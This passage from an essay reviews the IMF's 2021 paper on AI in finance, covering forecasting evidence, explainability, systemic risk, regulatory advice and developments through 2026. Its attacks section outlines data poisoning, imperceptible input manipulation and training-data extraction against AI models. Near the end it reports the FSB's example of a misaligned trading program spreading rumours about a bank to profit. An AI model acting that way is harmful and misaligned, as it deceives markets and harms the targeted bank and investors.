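The paper's other efficiency claim backed by test data is that machine learning often forecasts the economy more accurately and robustly than methods based on linear regression. Boukherouaa and colleagues cite Bolhuis and Rayner (2020), *Deus ex Machina?*, for this. Their sentence closely follows one in that study's introduction, where Bolhuis and Rayner summarise other people's work and say that this literature was only "beginning to emerge", a qualification the IMF paper leaves out.

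Bolhuis and Rayner's test covers one country, Turkey. They used 234 economic series to estimate quarterly GDP growth from 2012 to 2019, and compared three machine learning methods with a *factor model*, which condenses many indicators into a few common trends. The factor model's typical error (the root mean square) was 1.66 percentage points. Each machine learning method reduced this by 18 to 24 percent, and averaging their forecasts reduced it by about a third, to 1.10. The machine learning methods remained more accurate than the factor model in volatile quarters.

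Bolhuis and Rayner's result hasn't generalised well. Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn (2025), in *GDP Nowcasting Performance of Traditional Econometric Models vs Machine-Learning Algorithms*, ran a much larger comparison with data from China, France, India, Mauritius, Türkiye and Vietnam. Traditional models tended to perform best. Machine learning did better only in Türkiye and India, where the best models were the lasso and a close relative, which are among the simplest machine-learning methods. Bolhuis and Rayner had left such methods out because they thought them unstable when indicators jump.

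The likely reason is a shortage of data. More than half of the world's countries have fewer than 100 observations of GDP, according to Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn, and a complex model will overfit a series that short. A large bank has records on far more borrowers, so the poor results with GDP are no reason to expect poor results with loans.

### The digital divide between countries

Lack of data is also a problem for AI lending in poor countries. Boukherouaa and colleagues expect cheaper credit assessment to help most where no established credit registry exists. But a model learns to predict default from records of who repaid, and a country without a registry has few such records. A lender could use a model from abroad, but it might misjudge local borrowers. Or the lender could make many small loans and accept early losses while it collects repayment records, which is easier for a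 big technology company than for a village bank.

"Powering the Digital Economy" warns that the digital divide could widen because developing economies lack investment, access to research and skilled people. It also cites Alonso and others (2020), who found that new technology could draw investment towards rich countries where automation is already established, at the expense of jobs in poorer ones.

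"Powering the Digital Economy" recommends investment in four areas, taken from the IMF's 2020 outlook for sub-Saharan Africa: infrastructure, policies for a supportive business environment, skills, and frameworks for managing risk. It judges global efforts so far to be limited and calls on international organisations to transfer knowledge and raise money. These recommendations are hard to disagree with, but the paper gives no costs or priorities, so it doesn't help a finance ministry that can afford only one of them to choose.

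Firms in developing economies reported high deployment in the 2026 Cambridge survey, so adoption rates are no longer a good measure of the gap. The capacity to govern the technology may be a better measure, and central banks in emerging economies are behind on it. On its *Artificial Intelligence* page, the IMF now describes many economies as dependent on a few leading models and on concentrated computing power that are beyond their reach, which widens a "resilience gap" between leaders and laggards. A bank in a poor country that rents a foreign model counts as an adopter in surveys, but it has little say if the supplier raises the price or withdraws the service.

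## The risks it argued for, its advice, and the response

In an annex to the 2021 paper, Boukherouaa and colleagues list 18 risks, including dependence on an outside supplier, and group them by source. The last column of this table adds an invented example from each group for a bank that uses a loan model.

| Source | Risks | Example for a lender |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Poor quality, leaks of private information, embedded bias | The records include very few young borrowers |
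| Algorithm | Failure when conditions shift, unexplained decisions, leaks, bias, poor control of development | The bank can't tell a refused applicant why |
| Cybersecurity | Ordinary human or software failures, corrupted training data, manipulated inputs, theft of the model or its data | Somebody slips false records into the training data |
| Technology management | Weak capacity to run AI, dependence on suppliers | The supplier has an outage and lending stops |
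| Systemic | Dominant suppliers, uniform risk assessments, rapid spread of errors, gaps in regulation | Many banks misjudge the same borrowers at once |

The annex gives no likelihoods or estimates of damage, so a supervisor can use it as a checklist but not to set priorities. Bias and privacy appear under both data and algorithm, which is reasonable because a model can leak a customer's details even when the bank keeps the original records safe. The annex omits the tendency of automated lending to amplify booms and busts, which the main text discusses.

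### Decisions that are hard to explain

Boukherouaa and colleagues call a model explainable if someone can show how its inputs contributed to its results as a whole and to each individual outcome. Many machine learning models are not explainable in this sense. Their formulas may be too complicated to follow, their users may not know all the inputs, or the result may combine several models. Biased data or an unsuitable method can then go unnoticed.

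A box in the paper lists remedies. A bank can choose a simple model from the start. It can build a simple second model that imitates the complicated one, though nobody can guarantee that it does so faithfully. Or it can explain one decision at a time, for example with *Shapley values*, which divide a prediction among the inputs.

Suppose the average applicant has a 5 percent risk of default, and the model gives one applicant 16 percent. Using only her income, it would have given her 8 percent. Using only her missed payments, it would have given her 9 percent. Income therefore adds 3 points if it comes first and 7 points if it comes second, and its Shapley value is the average of the two:

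$$\phi_{\text{income}}=\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(8-5)+(16-9)\big]=5$$

The same calculation gives 6 points for missed payments, which brings the total to the 11 points between her and the average applicant. The bank can now tell her what counted against her. But the calculation only shows how the model reached 16 percent, and that estimate may still be wrong.

Explaining a model also carries a risk, since outsiders who understand it may be able to manipulate it. Boukherouaa and colleagues describe a general trade-off in which flexible models are more accurate and simple ones are easier to explain. That trade-off does not always hold, because traditional models tended to do best in the later comparison of GDP forecasts across six countries. A bank should at least check that its complicated model is more accurate before accepting that nobody can explain it.

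### Models in changed conditions

The best-documented risk in the paper is that a model will fail when conditions no longer resemble its training data. Early in the pandemic, average US credit scores improved even though Americans lost jobs in record numbers and defaults rose. Boukherouaa and colleagues attribute this to temporary relief measures that the algorithms did not take into account. A borrower on a payment holiday misses no payments, so they look as safe as someone who still has a salary.

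With invented numbers, suppose 2 percent of borrowers with clean records normally default. Then a relief program begins, and one in five clean records is clean only because of a payment holiday. If 30 percent of the people on payment holidays eventually default, the true rate among borrowers with clean records is

$$0.8\times 2\%+0.2\times 30\%=7.6\%$$

A model trained on data from earlier years will still predict 2 percent. More records from those years won't help, because a clean record no longer means what it did then.

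An old-fashioned scorecard that counts missed payments would make the same mistake, so the example is weak evidence of a problem specific to machine learning. The problems banks reported with their own models in the Bank of England's survey are more relevant. Nontraditional data could add to the problem, because a lender that has collected location or browsing data for only a few good years has none from a recession to train its model on.

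Boukherouaa and colleagues recommend good software development practices: testing, constant monitoring, and assigning different duties to different people. They don't discuss what a bank should do when monitoring shows a model is failing, such as going back to manual assessment.

### Attacks and leaks

The cybersecurity section is about attacks on AI models themselves. In *data poisoning*, an attacker corrupts the examples from which a model learns. The attacker needs privileged access, but ordinary tests may never reveal the corruption. In an *input attack*, the attacker alters the data given to a sound model. The paper reproduces a well-known demonstration in which changes too small for people to see led a program to label a picture of a panda as a gibbon.

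Other attacks recover the model or its training data, sometimes just by sending queries and studying the answers. A milder version reveals only whether a particular person's record was in the training data, but even that can do harm. If a bank trained a model only on customers who had defaulted, anyone who found out that a person's record was in the data would know that the person had defaulted. Boukherouaa and colleagues also warn that AI can identify people in anonymized data from their behavior patterns, and that current privacy laws don't deal with attacks that reconstruct training data.

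"Powering the Digital Economy" cites technical research on the attacks it describes, but no case of one against a bank. Readers can learn from it that the attacks are possible, but not whether they are common.

### Shared suppliers and shared mistakes

"Powering the Digital Economy" argues that AI could create systemic risks when many firms use it at once. AI is highly specialised, and a supplier with more customers and data can often offer a better product, so a few suppliers could come to serve most of the industry. If one failed, many banks would lose the same service at the same time.

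Their customers may also make the same mistakes. Imagine three lenders whose models each wrongly reject a sound borrower 10 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three reject the same sound borrower is

$$0.1\times 0.1\times 0.1=0.001$$

or 0.1 percent. If all three use one model, it is 10 percent. Out of 100,000 sound borrowers, 100 would be refused everywhere in the first case and 10,000 in the second. Yet each lender's own error rate is 10 percent either way, so a supervisor who examines the banks one by one will see no difference.

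The same reasoning applies to loans that go bad. If each lender's losses have variance *σ²* and the correlation between any two lenders is *ρ*, the variance of their total losses is

$$3\sigma^2+6\rho\sigma^2$$

This is three times as large when the lenders share all their errors (*ρ* = 1) as when they share none (*ρ* = 0). Average losses are the same in both cases, but lenders that share their errors have their bad years together, so no healthy rival can take over the lending.

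These examples exaggerate what AI adds, because many American lenders already relied on the same few credit scores. The Financial Stability Board's *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that AI could even make firms less alike if it helps them build their own strategies.

Boukherouaa and colleagues also expect automated lending to amplify booms and busts. When defaults fall, a model that learns from recent data rates borrowers as safer, and lenders lend more. Easier credit helps people keep up with their existing debts, so defaults fall again. When defaults rise, the reverse happens. Loan officers have always behaved like this, but AI could speed up the cycle and make it harder to see. American mortgage software in the 1990s is a partial precedent. Its automated rules loosened credit across the market and pushed up house prices, but this doesn't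 show that the models then learned from the boom.

Boukherouaa and colleagues list six ways in which AI could destabilise the financial system. None of their arguments rests on a crisis that AI caused, and the only source they cite for these risks is *Deep Learning and Financial Stability*, a 2020 working paper by Gensler and Bailey, in a footnote. The Financial Stability Board's 2024 report relies on Gensler and Bailey's paper for the claim that models with similar training data tend to make correlated predictions.

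A year later, the Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) still found little empirical evidence that such correlations affect markets, and no direct way to measure them. It mentions one study that linked ChatGPT outages to changes in trading volume and volatility. This suggests that many investors relied on the same tool, but not that the tool made them trade alike. Financial crises are rare, so a few years without one are weak evidence of safety, but they also leave regulators with no estimate of how much it is worth paying to prevent one.

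### The advice

Boukherouaa and colleagues suggest that regulators match the level of explainability they require to a decision's impact. A refused mortgage, for instance, would need a fuller explanation than a chatbot's answer about opening hours. They want cybersecurity rules to cover threats specific to AI, with systems to detect and report attacks and protection for training data. They also call for clear minimum standards, supervisors with technical skills, consumer education, and international cooperation.

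"Powering the Digital Economy" gives regulators very little detail on what to write into a rule. It sets no maximum error rate, no market share at which a supplier becomes systemically important, and no deadline for reporting an attack. Its cybersecurity advice goes furthest, stating that firms "should be required" to have protective measures, but leaves most of the details open. On explainability, it suggests only that regulators "could explore the possibility" of different levels. Some vagueness is sensible in advice for countries with very different laws, but two regulators could both follow the paper and write rules with almost nothing in common.

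Minimum standards could also make the systemic problem worse. If every bank has to satisfy the same test, many will buy the same few products known to pass it. The Financial Stability Board warned in 2024 that models calibrated to similar risk standards can produce uniform risk assessments, citing Shabsigh and Boukherouaa's 2023 note on generative AI. The 2021 paper doesn't discuss this conflict.

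The other main recommendation is a national AI strategy. According to the third annex, 60 countries and the European Union had strategies that together contained more than 600 policy initiatives. The annex draws a few lessons from them: set clear objectives, open up access to research, train more people, and pay attention to ethics. In their conclusion, Boukherouaa and colleagues say that AI in finance "has proven to be most effective" where such strategies exist, but they offer no evidence for this. The annex does not compare outcomes between countries with and without a strategy, and they write in its introduction that they take no view on the strategies' quality.

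By 2021, regulators in Singapore and the Netherlands had published principles for AI in finance, while other authorities thought their existing rules were enough. The disagreement has continued, but the authorities that the Financial Stability Board interviewed for its 2025 report preferred rules that apply to any technology and planned to add AI-specific ones only if necessary.

### Reception and citations

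The earliest responses came from inside the IMF. On 29 October 2021, a week after publication, Adrian (2021), in *AI and Regtech*, presented much the same benefits, risks and advice to a workshop on AI and finance. Tobias Adrian ran one of the two departments that had issued the paper, so the speech is not an independent endorsement. He added one idea that is not in the paper, imagining a closed loop in which AI applications would handle lending, compliance, oversight and even corrective action by communicating directly with one another. Shared errors would be more dangerous in such a system, because the supervisor's model might have the same blind spot as the bank's.

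Li (2021) stressed in *Opening Remarks by Deputy Managing Director Bo Li*, given at the IMF's public event in November, that AI, data policy and cyber risk are closely connected. Li mentioned loans to small businesses that had never had a bank as one possible benefit of AI, and included opacity, bias and greater interconnectedness among its risks.

The research service Macro Hive published a summary for investors by Sam van de Schootbrugge, who called the paper a "clear high-level overview" and did not dispute any of its arguments. Van de Schootbrugge adds that McKinsey's $1 trillion estimate is a yearly figure, a detail missing from the IMF paper. Van de Schootbrugge also presents the paper's 25 percent figure for credit losses as an established result, without mentioning that it came from a simulation.

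The Financial Stability Board's 2024 report cites the 2021 paper once, in a footnote about how the pandemic made firms more willing to use AI. It cites the 2023 note instead when discussing risks, in six footnotes on correlated trading, uniform risk assessments and cyberattacks. The Board's 2025 report cites neither.

The Financial Stability Board published its own report on AI in 2017, four years before the IMF paper, so the similarity between their lists of risks is poor evidence that the IMF influenced the Board. The Board's 2024 report credits its 2017 report with the idea that a shock could hit firms using the same models and data as if they were a single institution.

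### The same risks in 2026

Cyber risk has changed the most. The 2021 paper covers attacks on AI but not attackers who use AI. By 2026 such attackers were the IMF's main worry. That April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from general release because of the model's hacking abilities. In internal tests, the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026) uses the model as its leading example.

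They argue that the speed and scale of attacks are a greater danger than new kinds of attack. Banks share cloud services, operating systems and open-source software, so an attacker who quickly finds one flaw can use it against many banks before anyone has fixed it. Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) report in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* that software providers had almost no time to fix the flaw in more than 70 percent of the exploited cases reported so far that year, more than double the share in 2021. Their figures don't show how much of the increase is due to AI.

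Adrian and colleagues make seven recommendations, which put more emphasis on containing damage than the 2021 advice did. Banks should divide their networks so that an intruder who gets into one part can't reach the rest, and authorities should rehearse attacks that hit several institutions at once. This advice is more practical than anything in the 2021 paper, but it still sets few thresholds. For example, it says firms should report serious incidents promptly, but not within how many hours. The note's references include the 2023 work but not the 2021 paper, although Rangachary Ravikumar worked on both the note and the paper.

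Dependence on outside suppliers has also grown, at least in Britain. The Financial Stability Board reports that they provided 17 percent of AI uses in UK finance in 2022 and 33 percent in 2024. Over the same period, the top three model suppliers' share of all the model suppliers that firms named rose from 18 to 44 percent. But firms rated only about 16 percent of the uses from outside suppliers as highly material, so many banks could probably have coped with an outage.

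Worries about similar models persist, but they now focus more on trading than they did in 2021. In *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change*, Adrian (2026) writes that future flash crashes may come less from coding errors than from many AI systems reacting to the same news at the same time. He advises authorities to map which firms depend on which suppliers and to plan for simultaneous outages. He also warns them against policies that favor a few approved suppliers, as minimum standards can.

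Public authorities have been slow to build the monitoring that the 2021 paper recommended. The Board surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses. Most respondents collected data on AI adoption, but fewer than half did so every year, and only a few had any data on whether AI was making firms behave alike.

Explainability remains a problem, and generative AI has made it harder to check a model's work. A bank can compare a default prediction with what the borrower later did, but a written answer is harder to score and may contain a *hallucination*, a false statement that sounds confident. The Board's 2024 report covers hallucinations and several other risks that are missing from the 2021 paper, including fraud with fake voices and video, and disinformation, such as the fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon that appeared to move American share prices briefly in May 2023.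 The Board also discusses misaligned systems, which pursue a goal in ways that break the law or harm others. For example, a trading program told only to maximise profit might spread rumours about a bank after betting that its shares will fall.

The 2021 paper also didn't foresee that the AI industry itself could become a financial risk. Vamvakidis and Wu warn that disappointing profits could set off a fall in the prices of AI-related assets. They reviewed 14 deals since 2023 in which AI firms financed one another, providing about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt in exchange for $1.4 trillion in promised future revenue. If a firm that received the money gets into trouble, its partners lose expected sales and the value of their investment at the same time. A bank that holds some of the debt could lose money this way even if it has never used AI.
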